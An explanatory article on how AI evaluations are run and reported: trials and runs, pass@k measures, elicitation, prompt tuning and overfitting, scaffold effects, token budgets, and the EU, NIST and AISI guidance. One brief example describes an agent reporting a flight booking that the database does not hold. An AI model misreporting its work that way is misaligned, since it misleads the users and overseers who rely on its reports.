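# Running and Recording AI Evaluations: Settings, Repeated Runs, Variance and Elicitation

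## What happens when an AI model is evaluated

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the process as giving a system tasks, checking its answers or actions, and producing a score. Developers use these scores to decide whether a model is ready for release. Companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

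An evaluation score depends on both the model and how somebody ran the test, including the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the amount of text the model could produce, the number of attempts and the computer it worked on. Two competent teams can therefore put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores. Following one question from beginning to end is the easiest way to see where these choices come in.

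### One item, from prompt to log

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes an illustrative task. The model has to fix a flaw in a website's code that lets people log in with an empty password. A single task or question like this is called an *item*.

The evaluator starts an *evaluation framework*, software such as Inspect that sends items to a model, handles errors, scores the answers and keeps the records. The framework first builds the prompt, which for this item contains general instructions, a description of the flaw and a list of three tools for reading files, editing them and running tests.

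The framework then sends the prompt to a provider, the company whose servers run the model. This is often the developer, but several firms may serve the same model. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?* distinguishes two steps that follow. The server first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then generates a continuation one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the server picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

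Options that affect this process are called *inference settings*. The best known is *temperature*, which controls how evenly the server draws from the candidate tokens; at zero it always takes the most likely one. When the server draws at random, reusing a *seed*, the number that starts its random number generator, lets it repeat the same random choices. Neither setting guarantees identical text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

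Suppose the model's first output is a request to read the file that handles passwords. The request is only text in an agreed format, and the model cannot open the file itself. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies prompts and tools and feeds results back so that the model can act as an agent. It recognises the request, opens the file inside an isolated environment and adds the contents to the conversation. The longer conversation goes back to the provider, the model writes again, and the loop continues until the model submits its work or hits a limit, such as its *token budget*, the most text it may process or produce in one attempt. A simple question and answer needs no loop. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together, and that an early mistake can spread through the later steps.

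Next, a scorer marks the result. In this example, it can run tests that try an empty password and check whether the site refuses it. Such a scorer checks the final state of the code, not the model's account of the repair. A flight-booking agent, for example, may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For answers that no simple program can check, evaluators use human markers or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that scores the first one's output.

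A score is only as reliable as the criteria used to assign it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the τ2-bench test even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

Finally, the framework writes the *log*, which contains the scores, any errors, the settings, and a *transcript* of every input and output during the attempt, including tool calls and their results.

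The *configuration* is everything the evaluator fixes for an evaluation: model version, provider, prompts, tools, settings, limits, hardware and scoring. Two evaluations can use the same benchmark (a published set of items) and still have different configurations. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe a comparison of three programs that all ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The programs gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. The averaging method also matters, because an average over all MMLU questions can differ by several percentage points from an average over the 57 subject scores.

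Evaluators often adjust the configuration so that the model shows the ability they want to measure, which is called *elicitation*. A model that keeps writing its tool requests in a slightly wrong format will fail the password item every time, even if it is good at repairing code. A clearer description of the tools may be all it needs. There is less agreement on how far elicitation should go. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, defines elicitation by the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The International Network asks only for a level relevant to the purpose of the test, which need not be the model's upper limit. Evaluators could therefore set up the same model quite differently depending on the definition, to show either what a determined attacker might get out of it or what an ordinary customer will see.

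### Items, trials and runs

One attempt by a model at one item is a *trial*. The model may repair the login page in one trial and fail in the next, with the configuration unchanged. A *run* is one pass over all the items under one fixed configuration. Three runs of a tiny evaluation with four items make twelve trials, and the results might look like this, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

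| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Success rate of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Score of the run** | **75%** | **25%** | **50%** | **Overall mean: 50%** |

Each column gives the score of a run and each row the success rate of an item. The overall mean is 6 successes in 12 trials. An evaluator who stopped after Run 1 would have published 75%, and one who happened to get Run 2 would have published 25%, and neither would have done anything wrong. (Four items exaggerate the swing. With several hundred, much of the luck cancels out.)

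Unlike the mean, the rows show that all of the variation between runs comes from items B and C, which the model solves on only some tries. The model fails item D in all three trials, but this is weak evidence that it can't solve the item. A model that solves an item one time in five will still fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails an item in every one of a hundred trials, the most likely explanation is a fault in the item.

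The same twelve marks also support other headline figures. The model solved three of the four items at least once, which gives 75%. This estimates *pass@3*, the expected share of items solved at least once in three trials. It solved one of the four every time, which gives 25% and estimates *pass^3*, the expected share solved in all three trials. The mean of 50% estimates *pass@1*, the expected share solved in a single trial. All three figures describe the model correctly, so a reader who sees "75%" without the name of the measure can't tell which ability it refers to.

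Other sources use different terms. Some software labels repeated trials "epochs". Anthropic calls the framework an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness". The International Network uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations given to a model.

### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

People who ask for a "reproducible" evaluation can mean different things. Some want exact repetition, with the same tokens, tool calls and marks, which is useful for finding bugs. Others want another team with the same configuration to get the same score, apart from differences that chance would explain (usually measured by the standard error). The transcripts may then differ from the first line. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* uses this second sense, since its definition calls for "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions. Still others want a fair comparison, in which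 a gap between two models comes from the models and not from a setup that happens to suit one of them.

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. If the evaluator in the example had saved the seed of Run 1 and the provider's server could replay the run perfectly, every rerun would give 75%. That agreement would add no evidence, because a team that started from a different seed should expect a score nearer 50%.

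The opposite case, reproducing a score without repeating any individual run, is common. For example, two teams might each complete a hundred runs on a commercial model and both get an average score close to 50%, even though no two transcripts match.

A score can also be highly reproducible and still be a poor basis for comparison. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on the school science questions in the ARC Challenge benchmark, using two common prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the program checks which possible answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. In the "MMLU style", the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the program checks which letter the model rates as most likely.

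| Model | Cloze | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |

The margins of error are all below three points. Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by about 10 points or about 46, depending on the prompt, and rerunning the same code should reproduce either gap. Falcon's 25.9% is roughly what blind guessing would score on four-option questions, so the lettered format seems to have hidden any science knowledge the model had. These are small models from 2023, and the size of the effect may well differ for current ones. Still, giving every model the same prompt doesn't ensure that the prompt suits them equally well.

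One option is to give each model a prompt that suits it, but an evaluator who tunes prompts by hand and keeps no notes may end up with a fair comparison that nobody else can reproduce. The International Network sensibly recommends that scoring always be the same for all models, while the prompt and inference settings may differ if the purpose is to find out what each model is capable of. In its advice on third-party evaluations, OpenAI similarly separates the claim that a model can plausibly produce some capability from claims about how models compare under equivalent conditions, and wants evaluation reports to specify which claim the setup was meant to test.

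### The main guidance, and whom it binds

In 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations. They proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Several bodies have since tried to write such standards, but none of their documents is a law.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* in May 2025. Patricia Paskov, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, also led this work, which several foundations and private donors funded. The suggestions cover four stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They apply to benchmarks and to human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. They are voluntary and are meant for companies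 with evaluation duties under EU law, third-party evaluators, policymakers and academic researchers.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes adoption as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The NIST centre behind the draft, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its new name, it co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).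 In November 2026, it announced its next evaluation draft, a separate document on uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The International Network's guidance openly builds on the NIST draft. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), presented the guidance in July 2026 as the network's first on best practice. It is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it has no legal force. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results or evaluating agents, although the authors think many of the practices apply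 to agents too.

The EU document comes closest to an obligation. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, but the EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Providers that sign the Code can show compliance by following it, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers evaluations.

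Under that chapter, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of methodological faults. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also relies on fair comparison between models, though not in this list. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider then no longer needs independent external evaluators for that risk. A configuration that suits the old model better than the new one could therefore help a provider get an exemption it should not have.

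## Getting the best from each model while keeping the comparison fair

An evaluator comparing several models must decide how much the setup may differ between them. The options include giving every model identical prompts and tools, running each model as its developer recommends, or tuning each with equal effort. These policies measure different things, and switching between them can reverse the ranking of two models.

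### Three policies and the questions they answer

An identical setup suits a company that has already built its product and only needs to choose a model for it, because the company will keep the same scaffold whichever model it picks. Researchers often use identical setups too, so that any remaining gap in scores can't come from a difference in prompts. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on software repairs, gave all seven scaffolds and three models the same prompts, running-time budgets and items.

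The result ranks the models in that setup, not by general ability. Even in an "identical" setup, an evaluator could hold every prompt fixed and still connect one of the systems badly. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that one scaffold (or "harness", as they and many other researchers call it) in the Claw-SWE-Bench project scored 19.1% when a minimal adapter connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full adapter.

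A customer buying a finished product needs to know what each model does in the setup its developer ships. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often coding agents use instruction files left for them, partly follows this approach. It ran each model at the default reasoning effort of its developer's own scaffold on 10 October 2026, which was medium for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and low for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who changes nothing would get those settings, but the results can't be used to say which model does better at equal effort.

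Developers use their own setups when they announce a model, and the choice of setup can change the score substantially. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists three results for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. The model solved 52.8% in a minimal scaffold, 63.2% in an open scaffold with more tools, and 63.7% in its developer's own. The survey advises readers to treat developers' figures as an upper envelope, not as controlled comparisons. This seems right, since rival developers may put different amounts of work into their setups.

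Selecting only the best result for each model can also make a comparison unfair. On its leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the research group Epoch AI lists only the best-performing scaffold for each model version. A model with submissions from twenty teams has more chances at a lucky high score than a model with submissions from two. Outsiders also can't always check the winning entry. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use public code alone to reproduce the 81.8% score reported for one scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6.

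A government institute worried about misuse wants to know what a capable outsider could get out of each model with a given amount of work, since an attacker won't stop at the default prompt. Under an equal-effort policy, the evaluator finds a prompt and tools for each model and puts the same work into each search, for example the same practice items, ten prompt variants and one engineer for a week. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* comes close to this policy. The institute standardised how its teams run such experiments to make the results more reproducible and easier to compare.

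Equal effort is hard to define, though. Hours, prompt variants and computing cost are all reasonable measures, but effort that is equal by one measure can be unequal by another. An engineer who has worked with one model for a year will find a good prompt for it faster than for an unfamiliar one. Ten prompt variants may be plenty for a model that only needs clearer instructions but far too few for one that needs different tools.

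Scoring stays the same under all three policies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators vary only prompts and settings, and does not let them do so when they are studying the prompt itself, such as whether it works better with one model than with another.

If a scorer rejects one model's correct answers because they are in bold type, the evaluator can either ask that model for plain text, which changes the prompt, or change the scorer to ignore bold type. If the evaluator changes the scorer, they need to mark every other model's outputs again with the new version.

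### Tuning on some items and testing on others

The AI Security Institute recommends starting an elicitation experiment by setting a baseline, choosing a method of analysis and running a small pilot study. The evaluator then tests changes against the baseline. These can include prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, improving the scaffold, having the system pick the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. The institute's checklist also covers finding and fixing egregious failures. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

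All this trying and comparing creates a risk of *overfitting*, which means choosing a setup that happens to do well on the practice items and no better than others elsewhere. The International Network calls tuning on the same items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy, which draws on the AI Security Institute's protocol, is to divide the items into three sets with no overlap:

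- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items. The evaluator reads the model's outputs on these closely and experiments by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which the evaluator compares prompts, settings and tools.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over and then uses once for the published score.

If a benchmark comes without such a division, evaluators should make their own and explain how they allocated the items.

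A worked example shows how large the mistake can be. An evaluator writes ten prompts for one model, which would solve 50% of an endless supply of items with any of them. The evaluator tests each prompt on a separate batch of 100 items, so the measured scores are independent and each has a standard error of 5 percentage points. By chance, some prompts will score 45% and some 53%, and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score.

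With ten independent draws from a bell curve, the highest lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The winning prompt will therefore show about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%, an inflation of 7.7 points for a prompt no better than the other nine. On new items it would fall back to about 50%. The inflation grows with the number of prompts tried:

| Equally good prompts tried | Average inflation of the winner |
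|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

The inflation is smaller when evaluators test all their prompts on the same items, as most do, because an easy batch raises every prompt's score and gives none an advantage. If the shared items account for half of the variance in each score, the inflation for ten prompts drops from 7.7 to about 5.4 points.

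Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the true success rates of the ten prompts also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would score about 10.9 points above the average prompt on the tuning items, but its true success rate would be only about 5.4 points higher, so the measured gain would be about twice the real one.

The table also shows why it matters to record every change tried. Without that record, a reader who sees a score of 57% can't tell whether it came from the only prompt tested or the best of fifty. The International Network asks evaluators to note what they changed, why, and how it affected the result, including the settings they discarded. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly to avoid duplicated effort.

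Tuning models unequally distorts a comparison more than tuning them equally. When two models each get ten prompts under the same conditions, luck raises each model's best score by about 7.7 points, so both scores are too high but the gap between them stays roughly right on average. When one model gets ten prompts and the other gets one, luck shifts the gap by the full 7.7 points in favor of the model with ten. This problem can affect the "similarly safe or safer" exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. If the reference model's score was the best of ten attempts and the new model's came from a single prompt, luck alone gives the reference model an advantage of about 7.7 points.

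### When there are too few items to split

A separate evaluation set removes the inflation, but splitting the benchmark leaves fewer items for the final test. With a 40-item benchmark, an evaluator following the suggested shares might keep 2 items for exploration, 28 for tuning and 10 for the final test. If the model solves about half of the items, the standard error of its score on 10 items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. Each item changes the score by 10 points, and a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 30% or 70%.

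The tuning set is also too small to identify the best prompt reliably. With 28 items, each prompt's score has a standard error of about 9 points, so a prompt that is truly 5 points better than its rivals will often score below one of them by chance. Moving items from the tuning set to the final test makes the final score more precise but the choice of prompt more arbitrary.

For a published claim, splitting the 40 items is better than using all of them both to choose the prompt and to report the score, though the result may be too imprecise to decide much. If all 40 served both purposes, each score would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the best of ten equally good prompts could score up to 12 points too high. That error may be smaller on average than the 16-point error from the split, but it always favors the model, and readers can't detect it from the published figure. The split's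 error can go either way, and an honest error bar shows readers how large it is.

The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets typically matters more, so a very large benchmark doesn't need to give 70–80% of its items to tuning. With 1,000 items, using 75% for tuning would leave 250 for the final test and give a standard error of about 3.2 points. Tuning on 200 items instead, which is enough to tell a clearly bad prompt from a good one, would leave 800 for the test and reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

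There are two ways to tune a setup for a benchmark of only 40 items and still use every item in the final score, though both have limits. The first is to tune on items from a similar benchmark, but the best setup for that benchmark may not be the best for this one. The second is cross-validation. The evaluator divides the items into four groups of ten, tunes on three groups, tests on the fourth, and repeats until each group has served as the test. This works only if a program does the tuning, because a person who has read the items in the first round can't forget them in the second. The score also describes the tuning procedure rather than any single prompt, since each round may choose a different one.

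A field can overfit to an evaluation set even when every team behaves well. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 items, all public, and *Meta-Harness* notes that several teams optimise their scaffolds for it directly. Each new entry benefits from what earlier entries revealed about which tricks work on those items. A high place on the leaderboard shows that a scaffold and a model do well together on Terminal-Bench 2, but it is weaker evidence of how well they do other command-line work.

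### The best scaffold depends on the model

This effort would be unnecessary if one scaffold brought out the best in every model. Several experiments from 2026 have tested this by keeping the models fixed and changing the scaffold around them.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one coding scaffold on 169 items from SWE-bench Verified. Both used Qwen3.6 with a context window (the most text a model can read at once) of 20,480 tokens, which is very small for this work. In the control, the scaffold showed the model the whole conversation, and the trial stopped when the window was full. In the treatment, the scaffold began shortening old tool results once the window was half full, but kept the newest four in full. Solved items rose from 43 to 72. The treatment solved 34 items that the control missed and missed 5 that the control solved.

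The treatment combined context management with a detector that warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing anything, and with safeguards that corrected or blocked some troublesome commands. Lewis didn't test these parts separately, though people often cite the result as the effect of context management alone. Each item had only one trial per configuration. The settings came from earlier development on the same families of benchmarks, not from a separate tuning set, so some of the gain may reflect a fit to these kinds of items.

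The advantage disappeared when the window was large. At 262,144 tokens, the control solved 102 items and the treatment 101. When the window was small, the treatment kept the model working for about twice as many turns in total as the control, which often filled the window before finishing a repair.

The same treatment, without retuning, also helped three other models, but by different amounts. Devstral went from 22 solved items to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8 therefore led Devstral by ten items in the control but by only one with the treatment. An evaluator who ran only the control, with identical prompts and tools for both models, would have reported that Qwen3.8 was clearly better.

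Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, took a scaffold apart more systematically. They varied planning, tools and context management across four models and two benchmarks, 176 settings in all. One of the comparisons replaced a set of predefined tools for reading, searching and editing files with a bare command line. These are the shares of items solved:

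| Model | SWE-bench Verified, predefined tools | SWE-bench Verified, command line only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predefined tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

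On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral and the largest Nemotron are nearly level with the predefined tools, but Nemotron leads by 24 points with only a command line. Both models get the same setup in each comparison, so using the same setup isn't enough to show which model is better at repairing software.

The transcripts give some idea of why. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that the command-line setup didn't have, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench trials ended that way. On SWE-bench, Mistral finished 32.8% of its command-line trials without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the predefined tools. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens at the command line, Mistral did better without them. The predefined tools also check edits for errors, so the setups differ in more than the list of tools, but that doesn't affect the point about rankings.

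Planning had a similarly uneven effect. An explicit, updated task plan raised the smallest model's score on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. It lowered the two strongest models' scores by 2.0 and 0.4 points and cut their cost per item by about 30%. Fan and colleagues ran each item once in each setting, so small differences in their results, including these two drops, may well be chance, but the large ones are far beyond what chance would explain.

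Other studies find that the scaffold matters much less. HarnessTax, by Melissa Pan and colleagues (2026), paired seven models with three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex CLI and pi). *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that the study sampled 30 items from each of two benchmarks, averaged three trials per item, and found that the scaffold changed cost far more than success. Thirty items are too few to rule out moderate differences. On one of the samples, the strongest pairing solved 97.8% of its trials, which leaves almost no room for another scaffold to do better.

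Liu and Han reached a similar result with more data. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with the same setup. No scaffold was consistently best. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench items, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of items in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. Cost differed between scaffolds by under 10% on some models and by three to four times on another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 items. It also found similar success rates, within 8 points of each other, while tokens per solved item differed by up to 40 times.

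Even so, Liu and Han found large effects in particular pairings. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on 445 items was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard items. The deficit with Qwen seems to come from how OpenCode handled responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code asked the model to continue, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode trials ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 trials, though chance could explain the improvement.

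This helps explain why the studies' results differ. Polished scaffolds with ample context and output limits do about equally well with most models. The large effects appear when something specific obstructs a model, such as a full context window, a missing tool that the model expects, or a response that gets cut off. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, concludes that picking the best scaffold raises scores about as much as picking the best model. But a public leaderboard probably includes weak scaffolds as well as polished ones, which would widen the gap between scaffolds' scores. Elicitation may therefore help more by finding and removing such obstacles than by polishing the wording of a prompt that already works.

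### Whether a tuned comparison is still a comparison

One objection to per-model tuning is that it makes score gaps hard to interpret. If one model ran with prompt A and another with prompt B, a 5-point gap could come from the models, the prompts or the engineers who wrote them, and nobody can separate these afterwards. In the worked example above, ten attempts against one produced a 7.7-point gap even though the models did not differ. Tuning also makes it harder for a third party to add another model to the comparison, because they have to imitate the tuning process instead of using a fixed setup.

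The usual reply is that a shared prompt isn't neutral. Whoever wrote it probably did so while watching how a particular model responded, so it may suit that model best. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2 scores consistent with this. In Terminus-Kira, a scaffold whose makers tuned it for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude scored 74.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.8%. In Terminus-2, which the paper pairs with an OpenAI model, Claude scored 62.9% and Gemini scored 68.5%. This evidence is weak because the 5.6-point gap is only about five of the 89 items, and both models did better in Terminus-Kira.

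Training can create the same kind of bias, because a shared scaffold would favour a model that had trained in it. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less.

However, models don't always do much better in their own developer's scaffold. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard items in each of three runs, against 37 and 38 in the two rival scaffolds. On a larger set of 391 items, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but that difference may be chance. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared developers' scaffolds with a neutral one on private coding items and found similar success rates, although the neutral scaffold cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved item.

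Whether to use a shared setup depends on the models under test. It is a reasonable choice when the transcripts show that every model can use the tools, finish its answers and stay within the context window. If a model fails because of the format, a shared setup is a poor choice, and the evaluator can fix that problem for that model, leave everything else alone and record the change. The prompts then differ in a few documented places, which is much easier to defend than adjusting the setup freely for each model.

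Where the budget allows, evaluators can run every model in every scaffold, as *Skill Roulette* and Liu and Han did, rather than choose a single setup. Seven models and three scaffolds make 21 combinations, even without repeated runs. A cheaper option is to publish two scores for each model, one from a common setup and one from a setup tuned for that model, with equal tuning effort for every model. Both scores should use the same scorer and evaluation items. If the models rank in the same order on both scores, the choice of setup made little difference to the ranking.

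If the models' order changes between columns, the reader should use the column that matches the intended use. A company whose system offers only a command line has good reason to prefer the large Nemotron over Mistral for software repairs. With the full set of tools, the two solve about the same share of items, so price may be the deciding factor. Fan and colleagues put the price per item at $2.33 for Nemotron and $3.14 for Mistral.

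## Token budgets and reasoning effort

A model with a good prompt and suitable tools can still fail because the evaluator stopped it too early. This has become more common with agents. A simple question may need a few thousand tokens, while an agent attacking a simulated network can keep making progress after tens of millions.

### What a budget limits

Evaluators can cap the tokens, turns, time or money that a trial uses, where a turn is one call to the model and the tool use that follows. Some token caps count only what the model writes, and others also count what it reads. The counts diverge quickly because the scaffold resends the conversation to the model at every turn. If an agent makes 50 calls and reads an average of 40,000 tokens per call, it reads 2 million tokens in total but may write only 50,000.

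Some agents also delegate work to other agents, and a cap on the main agent alone doesn't count the tokens those other agents use. *Transect* (2026) breaks down the token use of an agent that wrote a research paper. Coming up with the idea took about 22,000 tokens, while the sub-agents handling citations used about 5 million.

When a trial reaches its token cap, the framework stops the agent and scores whatever it has produced. A half-finished code repair may happen to pass its tests, but a question gets a zero if the agent was going to give its answer in the last line. Some evaluators tell the agent its budget so that it can plan. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, considers this ideal, since people also work differently with a day than with a week. It is unclear how much knowing the budget changes agents' scores.

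A long trial can fill the context window well before it uses up its token budget. With *context compaction*, the scaffold replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version so the agent can continue. It can do this many times, so a model that reads at most 200,000 tokens at once can still work through 10 million in one trial. Compaction loses detail, however, and an agent may repeat a failed command because the shorter version doesn't mention it.

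*Reasoning effort* is a setting, often low, medium or high, that influences how much a model thinks in writing before it answers or acts. It doesn't fix a number of tokens, and a model at high effort may still answer an easy question briefly. A hard token cap only determines where the output stops. Raising the effort under a tight cap can lower the score, because the framework cuts off more answers.

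### What larger budgets add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed measurements. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six models on each of five benchmarks: 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 100 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 public FrontierMath problems, 100 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 hard medical items from HealthBench. For the other two, they reused AISI's earlier results from 71 small hacking challenges and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

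The study combined larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. After each submission, the agent could try again. In one condition it received only a neutral acknowledgement, and in the other it learned whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned).

The table shows the average gain between the budget typical of published evaluations and the largest budget in the study. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

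| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

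McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond typical budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget grew by only about a third. Its score rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large but varied widely between models, with reported margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points respectively.

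In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarised the research with different numbers. Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by "~25%" on the software benchmarks, and increasing it to 5 million raised performance by "~22%" on Humanity's Last Exam. Neither figure is in the paper, and the summary doesn't specify whether they are relative gains or percentage points.

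The percentage gains are probably relative. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased the paper's average score by 11.9 points, so a smaller increase in budget can't have added 22 points. The average score at the cap was 41.7%, and a rise from 34.2% to 41.7% would be a relative gain of about 22%.

AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the hacking challenges only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 40% would take a budget of about 180 million tokens.

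Some trials end before the token budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues used an LLM judge to stop agents that kept submitting the same answer in different words. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved trials ended this way. More tokens wouldn't have helped those agents unless something also made them try a new approach.

### How newer models differ

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, and the study separates three possible reasons. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two trials, *reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

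Reach grew on every benchmark in this analysis. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted increase was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking challenges, but only about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved everywhere except on HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the hacking challenges they could solve, but there was no clear reduction in token use on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figures come from 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training.

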